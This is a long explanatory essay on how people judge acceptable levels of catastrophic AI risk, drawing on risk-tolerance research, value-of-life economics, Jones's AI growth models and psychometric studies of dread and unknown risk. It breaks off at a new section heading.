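# How ordinary people set acceptable levels of catastrophic AI risk

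## What it means to call a risk acceptable

An acceptable risk is one that a person or a society would agree to take, given its benefits and the alternatives. Engineers, regulators and psychologists have argued since the late 1960s about what level of risk is acceptable for nuclear power, cars, chemical plants and medicines, and how to find out. More recently, researchers and pollsters have begun to ask about catastrophic AI risk, meaning the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Most of the people such a catastrophe would affect have no part in building the technology. Finding out what level of risk they would accept does not settle whether their answer should bind the builders.

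The builders are the few companies that make frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some of their leaders, along with some forecasters, have published estimates of the chance of catastrophe, ranging from below 1% to above 10%. A company that starts a large training run or releases a model therefore accepts some level of risk, whether or not it states one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that releases a system, accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. At the time, companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. They decided implicitly, by developing and releasing models, and did not seek the consent of the people exposed to the risk.

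Regulating AI still involves deciding how much risk to tolerate. A law that bars models above some level of capability allows every model below it, so the legislators have tolerated whatever risk those models carry.

### Likelihood, worry and acceptance

Ruth, a hypothetical survey respondent, thinks there is a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, and she would accept a chance of 0.1%.

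Asking people how likely a catastrophe is, or how worried they are about it, doesn't show how much risk they would accept. Ruth puts the chance at 10%, but she may well say she is "not very" worried, because she is 71, has a sister in hospital and rarely thinks about the end of the century. A pollster has to ask her separately how much risk she would accept to learn that her limit is 0.1%, a hundredth of the risk she thinks the world is running. Her neighbour Tom puts the chance at 1% and would accept 2%, so he finds the current risk acceptable. If Tom is also an anxious man, a poll that asks only about worry will make him, rather than Ruth, look like the one who wants AI slowed down.

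Ruth's estimate of the risk reflects what she believes, while her limit reflects what she is willing to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) makes a similar distinction between pessimism, a matter of belief, and cautiousness, a matter of choice. Pessimists give bad outcomes a higher probability than the evidence best supports. Cautious people avoid options that carry a chance of the worst outcomes, even where a gamble would do better on average. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to change Ruth's mind, because good evidence that the true figure is 1% would cut her estimate by a factor of ten and still leave it at ten times her limit.

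Researchers use the term *perceived risk* for a person's judgment of either how likely or how serious a danger is. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that lay people can estimate yearly deaths from a hazard about as technical experts do. When asked how "risky" the hazard is, the same people also weigh its potential for catastrophe and its threat to future generations, so their risk ratings diverge from their own death estimates. When a survey asks about "the risk from AI", one respondent may therefore give a probability and another a judgment of how serious the danger is.

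People may call a risk acceptable when they only tolerate it. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, distinguishes the two attitudes. People *tolerate* a risk when they are willing to live with it for certain benefits, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and expect it to be reduced further where possible. They *accept* a risk when they will take it "pretty well as it is". Ruth might tolerate a 0.1% risk if developers keep working to lower it, but accept only 0.001%, so a survey that asks her for one figure could get either.

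*Risk tolerance* usually means the higher of the two, the most risk that a person says or shows they will accept. A *risk threshold* is a limit on estimated risk that a company or regulator writes into a rule, above which an activity may not go ahead. Legislators may or may not base a threshold on what people tolerate. Both differ from the risk that people live with because they have no choice. Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, but she has nowhere else to live, so it would be odd to treat her living with that risk as agreement to it.

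### Why no number is acceptable in itself

Suppose a surgeon offers an operation with a 5% chance of killing the patient. A patient with an otherwise fatal disease may accept at once, while someone who wants a straighter nose should refuse. If a second surgeon can cure the same disease with a 1% chance of death, the sick patient no longer has reason to accept the first operation, even though that operation has not changed.

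*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reused instructions from a 1978 questionnaire, which told people that the ideal risk is zero but that an acceptable level is one that is "good enough", meaning that making the activity safer would not be worth the restrictions or changes required. For instance, drug makers could make medicines safer by weakening them, and governments could make roads safer by lowering speed limits, but people would lose something in each case. The instructions also allowed for an activity being so safe already that society could let it become riskier.

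Fox-Glassman and Weber also describe a simple model of the trade-off:

RT = PB − b × PR

Here RT is a person's willingness to take the risk, PB is the benefit they perceive, PR is the risk they perceive, and *b* is the weight they put on risk relative to benefit. A person is indifferent when RT is zero, so the largest risk they would take is PB divided by *b*, and doubling the benefit doubles that limit. Two people who agree on every fact can still accept different risks because they differ in *b*. The model has no separate term for alternatives, so the benefit has to be measured as the gain over the next best option, as with the second surgeon. The model also assumes that enough benefit can make up for any risk, which some people may reject when the harm is human extinction.

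Ruth's 0.1% is therefore incomplete unless we know what benefits she expects in return and what she thinks the alternative is. She might be thinking of cures for several cancers or of slightly better office software. She might assume that the alternative to building advanced AI now is never building it, building it more safely ten years later, or watching another country build it first. Each of these assumptions could change her figure a lot, and if a survey doesn't specify them, respondents can make different ones.

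Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on who bears it and who benefits. The Health and Safety Executive gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people living nearby while people further away share the benefits. A person might accept a risk for her own profit but refuse the same risk for a stranger's profit.

A general ban on imposing risk without consent would be unworkable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If every resident of a town had a right against any action that raised her chance of death, nobody could drive there, and requiring everyone's actual consent would give each resident a veto over all the others. The entry offers a weaker principle, that people have a presumptive right not to be put at risk by others, which can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair exchange of risks and benefits that works to their advantage. Driving meets this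 condition because drivers endanger each other about equally and all get to drive. Whether frontier AI could meet it depends on how widely its benefits spread, and at present the people exposed to a global catastrophe far outnumber those with a stake in the companies.

### Units of risk

A risk percentage means little without a stated period or occasion. "A 5% risk" could mean 5% this year, 5% by 2100 or 5% every time a company releases a model, and these are very different risks.

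*Risk per exposure* suits activities that people do in countable amounts. The Health and Safety Executive put the risk of death from solo rock climbing at about 1 in 25,000 per hour. Someone who climbs for five hours every weekend, or 260 hours a year, therefore faces an annual risk of about 1 in 100, which matches the Executive's annual figure. For AI, the natural unit of exposure would be a training run or a release.

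*Annual probability* suits dangers that hang over everyone all the time. To convert a probability over a longer period, assume that the danger is the same every year. If the annual probability is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* years without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the probability over the whole period is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and, turned round,

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

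From the start of 2027 to the end of 2100 is 74 years. A 5% chance over that time comes to 0.069% a year, or roughly 1 in 1,400. Dividing 5% by 74 gives almost the same answer, but this shortcut only works for small probabilities. A risk of 1% a year adds up to about 52% by 2100, while multiplying 1% by 74 gives 74%.

*Expected deaths* are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Many technical fields call this product "risk". The table converts Ruth's two figures and the 5% example into expected deaths for a catastrophe that kills everyone, about eight billion people.

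| Chance by 2100 | Per year, spread evenly over 74 years | Per year, if it all falls within ten years | Per release, for 100 equally risky releases | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 700 | 1 in 95 | 1 in 950 | 800 million |
| 5% | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 195 | 1 in 1,950 | 400 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 74,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 8 million |

An even spread is not a very natural assumption for AI, because the danger could be concentrated in the years when systems first become able to escape control. Still, the annual figures allow a comparison with familiar dangers. In Britain around 1990, the average person's chance of dying in a traffic accident was about 1 in 10,000 a year. Spread evenly, Ruth's limit is about a seventh of that traffic risk, and her estimate of the actual danger is about fourteen times the traffic risk.

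A mistake about the time period can outweigh every other error in a survey. If Ruth answers "0.1%" meaning per year and the researcher records it as a figure for the whole century, the researcher understates her tolerance about seventyfold, since 0.1% a year comes to 7% by 2100. Rule-makers must also choose a period. Koessler and colleagues point out that a shorter period needs a lower limit because it covers less of the total risk. They suggest that twelve months might suit AI companies' business cycle, but note that a terrorist could need several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help, so a twelve-month limit would miss that harm.

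A limit on risk may apply to the total danger or only to what AI adds to an existing danger, such as cyberattack. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Expected deaths are easy to add up, but they leave out things that many people care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so anyone who goes by expected deaths must choose the second risk. A person who would rather avoid the larger disaster gives extra weight to catastrophe, which is not an arithmetic error. For extinction, the measure also omits everyone who would have lived later, and it counts a permanent loss of human control as zero if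 nobody dies.

### How safe is safe enough?

The phrase has served since the 1970s as shorthand for the whole problem. People have tried to answer it in four main ways.

Researchers can infer which risks people accept from what they do. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a *revealed preference*. The engineer Chauncey Starr applied the idea to technology in 1969. According to Slovic and colleagues, Starr assumed that society had reached a roughly optimal balance of risks and benefits by trial and error, so records of existing activities would show what people accept. Behaviour is useful evidence because people bear the consequences of their choices. But the inference works only if people knew the risk and had a real choice, and Ruth has no choice about AI.

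The obvious alternative is to ask people, as Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) did in *How safe is safe enough?*, in deliberate contrast to Starr. A preference that people report is called a *stated preference* or, by psychologists, an *expressed preference*. Surveys can cover harms that have never occurred, which is almost essential for studying catastrophic AI risk. But respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly. Many will never have considered what chance of human extinction they would accept, and may form a preference only when asked, which psychologists call a *constructed preference*.

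Organisers of citizens' panels and similar bodies try to deal with this by giving participants information, time to deliberate and a chance to hear one another's arguments before asking for a judgment. Public debate and elections partly serve the same purpose for a whole country. The Health and Safety Executive thought that major imposed risks, like other large transfers of benefits and costs, could be settled only through public discussion, representative institutions and the law.

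The remaining option is to leave the decision to experts, as regulators have mostly done in practice. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and that few had systematically weighed costs against benefits. Experts are clearly better than the public at estimating how likely an accident is, though even their estimates are unreliable for frontier AI. It is much less clear that they are better at deciding how much to value future generations, or how cautious to be when nobody knows the odds. The Executive, itself a body of experts, held that the people who bear a risk should share in the final judgment of whether it is tolerable, and that they are entitled to the best technical advice in making it.

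## What people's behaviour implies about the risks they accept

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr looked in accident records for a rule to judge new technologies by. He assumed that trial and error had balanced risk and benefit in the past, and that the same pattern would hold for the next technology.

### Starr's curves

For each activity, Starr estimated deaths per person per hour of exposure and the benefit in dollars per person per year. For voluntary activities, such as hunting, the benefit was what the average participant spent. For involuntary ones, such as exposure to the hazards of electric power, the benefit was what the activity added to the average person's income. Starr then plotted risk against benefit, with one curve for voluntary activities and another for involuntary ones.

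The gap between the two curves suggested that people accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Both curves seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people might accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Starr also thought that people used the death rate from disease as a yardstick, because the risk of car travel had settled slightly below that rate by the time almost everyone travelled by car.

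Taken literally, these results imply a limit for AI risk, though Starr didn't calculate one and the data can't support it. A person has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of dying in any given hour, according to Econlib's encyclopedia entry on risk and safety, and disease accounts for most of that. If the risk of dying from disease is the ceiling for voluntary risks, the ceiling for involuntary ones is a thousandth of that, or about 1 in 114,000 a year. From 2027 to 2100 this adds up to 0.065%, not far from Ruth's 0.1%.

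Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's figures. Part of the evidence for the cube law came from miners, whose accident rates rose with about the third power of their wages. Most of a miner's wage pays for the work, whatever the danger. Otway and Cohen therefore subtracted $2.00 an hour, about the average pay for the basic work of coal mining in 1967, and the relationship between danger and the remaining pay became roughly linear. An earlier re-analysis that they cite added more states and other kinds of mining, and found no grounds for inferring any relationship.

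The other activities fit no better. The best-fitting exponent for the voluntary data was 1.8, not 3. The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had assigned no benefit to one of them, natural hazards, so that point's position was arbitrary. The other three points (motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power) gave an exponent of about 6. With these exponents, doubling the benefit multiplies the accepted risk by 3.5 for voluntary activities and by 64 for involuntary ones. The two fitted curves also cross, so there is no fixed ratio between them.

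Otway and Cohen acknowledge that three or four points are too few to fit a curve. Each point also depends on guesswork. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen used the economic output of the utilities and got at most $100. If accepted risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold difference in the benefit changes the accepted risk by a factor of 1,000, as large as Starr's whole gap between voluntary and involuntary risks.

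Starr had attached caveats that many later readers ignored. Otway and Cohen rejected only his numbers, and agreed that people's control over a risk and their ability to avoid it seem to affect whether they accept it. Three years later, Fischhoff and colleagues tested Starr's claims by surveying people.

### Why tolerating a risk is not accepting it

The main problem is that a death rate measures what happened to people, which is weak evidence of the risks they agreed to. Better data would not have fixed this.

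People act on the risk they perceive, while the records contain the actual risk. A worker who breathed asbestos dust before anyone had told him it was dangerous accepted a dusty job, but we can't conclude that he accepted the risk of cancer. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg raised this problem in *Note on Starr's analysis*, where he also pointed to thrills. A climber may enjoy the danger itself, in which case the risk is part of the benefit and the two can't be plotted on separate axes.

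People may also take a risk knowingly because they have no better option. Otway and Cohen noticed that larger coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones, although the smaller mines had higher accident rates. This pattern suggests a shortage of good jobs more than a willingness to accept danger in exchange for higher pay.

Lack of power is even harder to tell apart from acceptance. Starr included the Vietnam War in the analysis and found that its risk, "as seen by society as a whole", was close to the ordinary risk from disease. Even if the country had accepted this risk, many of the people most exposed to it were conscripted soldiers who had not been free to refuse.

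Starr's premise that societies arrive at acceptable risks by trial and error is also hard to apply to catastrophic AI risk. Trial and error works for cars because a country can count the dead, change the roads and try again. Human extinction would leave nobody to make the correction, so a society that runs this risk can't have learned to accept it that way.

### The value of a statistical life

Economists use behaviour more narrowly, by looking at how individuals trade money against small risks. Suppose two jobs are identical except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 more. If 10,000 people take the riskier job, they earn an extra $10 million between them and can expect one extra death. Their choices put the *value of a statistical life* at $10 million. The general rule, given in the textbook chapter *Valuing Life*, is to divide what someone would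 pay for a risk reduction by the size of the reduction. The result is a rate for trading money against small risks, not the amount someone would accept in exchange for certain death.

Because real jobs differ in many ways at once, researchers usually collect data on thousands of workers and use regression to estimate how pay changes with the death rate, after allowing for things like education and industry. They also study what buyers pay for safer products, or ask people directly. In the case of the coal mines, a researcher who forgot to allow for the size of the mine might wrongly conclude that danger lowers wages. Dangerous jobs also attract people who mind danger less, so wages in those jobs may understate what everyone else would demand.

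In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones notes that US government agencies routinely value a statistical life at $10 million or more, and he applies that figure to AI. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's average income in the United States. That amount is more reasonable than it may seem, because it protects perhaps 40 years of remaining life and people could pay it over many years. Compensating eight billion people at that rate would cost $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year, although people in poorer countries would probably accept less.

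There are good reasons to doubt that this multiplication works for large risks. A 1% risk is a hundred times larger than the risk in the two-jobs example, and people may not put the same price on each unit of risk at that level. At a 50% risk the formula gives $5 million, more than almost anyone could pay to avoid it. Someone offered money to *take* a 50% risk might refuse any sum, because they could not spend it if they died. *Valuing Life* similarly argues that near-certain death differs in kind from the small risks people run when they choose a compact car.

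A catastrophe also destroys things that wage studies don't measure. A miner who accepts a dangerous job can expect his family to outlive him, spend the extra pay and perhaps collect insurance, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill his family too. Adding up the value of a statistical life for eight billion people counts each person's interest in their own survival, but leaves out their interest in their children surviving and in future people existing. Most of these corrections would lower estimates of the risk that people accept.

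### Jones's growth models

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for much faster economic growth. In the simpler of two models, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate *g* and carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. Another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here *c* is consumption per person and *v(c)* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the gain in consumption. Valuing the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at $10 million makes each year worth about $250,000. Jones put average US consumption at about $40,000, which makes *v* roughly 6. If AI brought growth of 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk today would be 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7% a year.

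Jones tried annual risks of 1% and 2%, both invented for illustration. At 2% people should stop immediately. At 1% they should go ahead, but only until *v* reaches 10, because life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer. How long that takes depends on how fast extra money loses its value to them, which economists call the curvature of the utility function. Jones uses a standard form,

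u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where *u* is a person's wellbeing, *ū* is a constant that makes life better than death, and *γ* sets the curvature. When *γ* is 1, a logarithm replaces the fraction, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and wellbeing can never rise above *ū*.

The result depends heavily on *γ*. With *γ* at 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer but running a 33% total risk of extinction. With *γ* at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having run a 4% risk. With *γ* at 3, the total risk falls to 2%.

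The second model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble at the start. If people decline it, they keep ordinary growth of 2% a year. If *U* is total expected wellbeing over time, the largest risk worth taking is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI, if everyone survives)

Jones calculated this for AI that brings 10% growth and for a "singularity" that immediately makes consumption infinite. In each case, Jones considered both an AI that leaves the death rate from other causes at 1% a year and one that halves it.

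| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer life | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The row for a curvature of 2 is the easiest to check by hand. On Jones's scale, an average American's wellbeing today is 6, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. A person choosing between staying at 6 forever and gambling for 7 should therefore accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of death. The cutoff in the table is half that, because ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of the same gain without the gamble.

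Longer life has no such ceiling. Jones describes its benefit as being "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, because both change the chance of being alive. In the model, future wellbeing loses 1% of its weight each year through discounting and another 1% through mortality. Halving mortality to 0.5% raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200 and makes a lifetime of constant wellbeing worth a third more. A 25% chance of losing everything exactly cancels that gain, so longer life justifies a risk of about 25% even without the extra consumption.

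Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With a curvature of 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, because more is at stake. If lifespans double, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. These figures assume a utilitarian planner who adds up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. A 71-year-old might not accept a 91% chance of death to extend the lives of people who would otherwise live to 100.

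The risk people should accept also depends on their income. With a curvature of 2, the first model's formula implies that someone who consumes half the US average should accept annual risks of up to 4%, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept at most about 0.8%. Jones expects poor people to be more willing to gamble for this reason. A single global limit would be too strict for some people and too lax for others, even if they all agreed about the facts and had the same curvature.

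The acceptable one-off risk ranges from about 2% to 95% in the table alone. Every cell uses the same value of life today, which is the only input that comes from wage and safety choices, so the spread comes from assumptions about curvature and about what AI will deliver. Jones didn't intend the numbers as a recommendation, and listed some important omissions. The models treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, whereas many people think extinction is worse. They also leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds a pause, and in its corrected code, pausing is the best choice under some assumptions.

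### Spending to reduce the risk

Jones's later paper takes it for granted that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend on making it safer. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the best share satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here means the percentage fall in risk for each 1% increase in spending. Jones starts with a cautious effectiveness of 0.01, a 1% risk of extinction, and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%, so spending nearly 2% of national income would be justified even if people cared only about themselves.

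The full model gives a higher figure. In the baseline case there is a 1% risk at the end of ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's national income would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of income every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The remaining risk is acceptable in the sense of the 1978 questionnaire, because reducing it further would cost more than it was worth. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was tiny or the spending hardly reduced it.

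The Covid-19 pandemic is a rough check on whether people would ever pay so much. The United States lost nearly 4% of its national income as people cut back on economic activity when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount. The comparison is also imperfect because people could lower their own chance of infection by staying at home in 2020, while nobody can lower their own risk from an AI catastrophe in that way.

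Government budgets, by contrast, seem to imply that people tolerate catastrophic risk. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that, by standard cost-benefit analysis, governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes than they do, even without any special concern for distant generations. Low public spending seems more likely to reflect inattention, or the fact that each country pays the full cost of its own precautions while the whole world shares the benefit, than people's actual preferences. If it did reflect their preferences, people would be demanding $100,000 to bear a 1% risk of death while being content for their governments to ignore risks of that kind.

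### What using AI reveals about consent

Suppose Ruth pays $20 a month for a chatbot and believes there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. She has judged that the chatbot's help is worth more than the money and any personal risks she has noticed, such as bad advice. But we can infer almost nothing from her subscription about whether she accepts the risk of catastrophe, because cancelling would leave her just as exposed to it.

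If Ruth's subscription does help to fund the next model, and raises the chance of human extinction by one in a trillion, the added risk costs her a thousandth of a cent at $10 million per statistical life. She would never notice that, but across eight billion people the cost is $80,000. Ruth can sensibly keep subscribing and also vote for a law that stops everyone, herself included, from funding the next model. Treating her subscription as consent to the risk would be a mistake, like treating a driver's commute as a vote against cleaner air.

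Refusing to use AI reveals only slightly more about the risks people accept than using it does. A person may avoid chatbots because she fears extinction or because she dislikes their writing. Even taking a job at an AI company is weak evidence that an engineer finds the risk acceptable, since turning it down would leave her with a lower salary and the same risk of catastrophe.

The companies do have some control over the danger, but their behaviour may not show what risk they would choose either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each gains from arriving first and bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In an illustrative scenario, they take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule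 that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and face a 4.1% chance. An observer who saw only the race would conclude that the laboratories accept a 75% risk, even though each would prefer the slower path if the others had to follow it too.

Medical research has a stricter test for consent. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, a textbook chapter, compares new technologies with experiments on human subjects, since both can expose people to unknown hazards. Researchers must tell subjects about the known risks and what remains unknown, and the subjects must agree voluntarily. Accepting a chatbot's terms of service doesn't meet that standard for catastrophic risk, because the user can't escape the risk by declining.

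## Rating studies of hazards: dread, voluntariness and benefits

Starr used accident records to infer what risks people accept. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein, Read and Combs asked people instead. They gave a long questionnaire to 76 people in Oregon, who were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, or their husbands. The study became the model for the *psychometric paradigm*, a research method in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and researchers use statistics to find the few dimensions that underlie the ratings.

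### The questionnaire

The list had 30 activities and technologies, from skiing and home appliances to handguns and nuclear power. Some participants judged only the benefits to society, such as jobs, enjoyment and health. For swimming, these benefits included swimsuit sales. Others judged only the risk of death, including indirect deaths such as those of miners who dig coal for power stations.

Each person ranked the 30 items, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the rest relative to it. A risk score of 200 meant that an item was twenty times as risky as the safest one. Because the scores have no unit, a score of 200 for nuclear power doesn't show how many deaths a year the person thought it caused.

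Everyone then judged whether the present risk of each item was acceptable, using the definition of "good enough" described earlier. Those who thought the risk too high wrote how many times safer the item would have to be, and those who thought an item safer than necessary wrote how many times riskier it could become. Finally, everyone rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales.

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the exercise online in 2013 with 75 Americans, keeping the same 30 items and nearly the same wording. The table lists the nine scales and the average 2013 ratings for two of the items.

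| Quality | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Timing of harm | immediate | delayed | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Known to those exposed | known precisely | not known | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Known to science | known precisely | not known | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Control | uncontrollable | controllable | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Newness | new | old | 3.7 | 5.7 |
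| Deaths at one time | one by one | many at once | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Dread | people are calm about it | people dread it | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Severity of a mishap | certainly not fatal | certainly fatal | 5.7 | 4.7 |

Both research teams warned participants that the task was "difficult, if not impossible", but compared it to voting on laws about handguns or nuclear power, which people also do without all the facts.

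### From a perceived risk to an acceptable one

The answers about safety give each item an *adjustment factor*. It is 3 for someone who wants the item three times safer, 1 for someone who is satisfied, and ½ for someone who would let it become twice as risky. The acceptable risk is then

acceptable risk = perceived risk ÷ adjustment factor

Ruth puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and would accept 0.1%. Dividing the first number by the second gives a factor of 100. Tom puts the chance at 1% and would accept 2%, which gives a factor of ½. The researchers averaged such answers using the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product. For Ruth and Tom it is about 7, meaning AI would have to be about seven times safer, although neither of them holds that view. An ordinary average would be about 50, because Ruth's factor is so much larger than Tom's.

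These are some of the results from the 2013 participants who rated risks. Some of the divisions are inexact because of rounding.

| Item | Benefit | Perceived risk | Adjustment factor | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 60 | 50 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| Nuclear power | 58 | 64 | 2.5 | 25.5 |
| Skiing | 21 | 29 | 12.1 | 2.4 |
| Handguns | 26 | 77 | 1.1 | 67.7 |
| Pesticides | 32 | 31 | 0.7 | 44.5 |

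People gave motor vehicles a perceived risk of 50 and wanted them to be 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable risk was 50 ÷ 7.9 = 6.3. Each person gave a score of 10 to the item they considered least risky, so cars would have to become safer than the safest item on the list to be acceptable. Pesticides could become riskier and still be acceptable.

It is hard to believe that Americans want skiing twelve times safer but handguns left roughly as they are. A few extreme answers may explain the result, even though it is a geometric mean. If 11 of the 33 people in this group had wanted skiing safer and the other 22 had been satisfied, the 11 would typically have had to ask for it to be about 1,800 times safer. The definition of "acceptable" may also have affected the result. A person who thinks handguns are very dangerous but that restricting them would have too many drawbacks is counted as accepting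 the risk.

In 1978, participants judged that an item should be safer half the time, that its risk was acceptable 40% of the time, and that it could be riskier 10% of the time. By 2013, the share of judgments that an item should be safer had fallen to 26%, and the share that its risk was acceptable had risen to 66%. Fox-Glassman and Weber think the main reason is probably that many of the activities had become safer, though the League's members may also have been stricter than the average American.

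The two studies disagree about Starr's claim that people accept greater risks for greater benefits. In the 1978 study, acceptable risk rose somewhat with perceived benefit, with a correlation of 0.42 among people who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits. With only 30 items, a correlation of 0.31 would arise by chance about one time in ten. In the 2013 study, both correlations were slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero.

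Participants also disagreed more about how much safer things should be than about how risky they were. On a scale from 0 (no agreement about the order of the items) to 1 (complete agreement), agreement among the 2013 participants was 0.50 for benefits, 0.37 for risks and between 0.21 and 0.28 for adjustment factors. The adjustment factor is the closest thing in these studies to a personal risk tolerance, but such low agreement makes it a poor basis for a common limit.

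### Dread and the unknown

The nine scales overlap a good deal. In the 2013 ratings, hazards that seemed poorly known to the people exposed also seemed poorly known to science, with a correlation of 0.85. Researchers use *factor analysis* to find a few underlying dimensions that could account for such overlaps. After putting all the scales on a common footing, they treat each rating as a weighted sum:

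rating ≈ a × (hazard's score on dimension 1) + b × (hazard's score on dimension 2)

The weights *a* and *b*, called loadings, differ between qualities but are the same for every hazard. For deaths at one time, the 2013 loadings were −0.18 and 0.85. Squaring them gives 3% and 72%, so the two dimensions account for about three-quarters of the differences between hazards on that scale. Across all nine scales, the two dimensions account for 84%.

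Researchers choose a name for each dimension by looking at which qualities have large loadings on it. Slovic's article *Perception of risk* (1987) is a standard reference for the names now in use. *Dread* groups hazards that people see as uncontrollable, fatal, catastrophic, involuntary and unfairly distributed. *Unknown risk* groups those that they see as new, unobservable, delayed and poorly understood by science. The division was less clear in the original study, where the dread scale loaded about equally on both dimensions (0.67 and 0.60).

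Handguns score high on dread but low on unknown risk, food colouring does the reverse, and power mowers are low on both. *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) reported that nuclear power was the outlier, at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked it as the riskiest of the 30 items, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' ratings closely followed annual deaths and had no relationship to any of the nine qualities.

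Some of this disagreement was about facts. Participants estimated how many more people nuclear power would kill in a disastrous year than in an average one. Almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths, and over 25% expected at least 100,000. An official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people and had about a one in two million chance of happening in a given year. The estimate of 3,300 covered only prompt deaths, and participants may also have been thinking of later cancers.

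By 2013 nuclear power had dropped to tenth place on unknown risk, perhaps because people had lived with it for longer. It still had the highest average dread rating of the 30 items.

In a larger set of hazards, which people rated on 18 qualities, Slovic and colleagues found that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted its risk reduced and strictly regulated. In the 2013 results, however, dread on its own had no reliable relationship with acceptable risk, and the two dimensions together accounted for only 21% of the differences in acceptable risk, compared with 60% of those in perceived risk. A technology's scores on these dimensions therefore seem a much better guide to how risky people will call it than to how much risk they will accept. Better-known hazards also received *higher* risk ratings in 2013, so people don't always consider unfamiliar hazards riskier.

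The unknown dimension may matter more after an accident. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but brought stricter regulation and large costs for the whole nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues thought people had taken it as a warning that nobody understood the technology well enough to control it. For each of 30 hazards, they asked 78 students to what extent an accident killing one or two people would serve as such a warning. The answers correlated 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with unknown risk and 0.92 with the two combined. In a related study, 21 women rated ten invented accidents, including a reactor accident that killed one person and a meteorite that killed 4,000 in a stadium. The death toll predicted how much grief they expected, but not how worried they would be or how much effort they thought society should put into preventing another.

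### Does voluntariness matter in itself?

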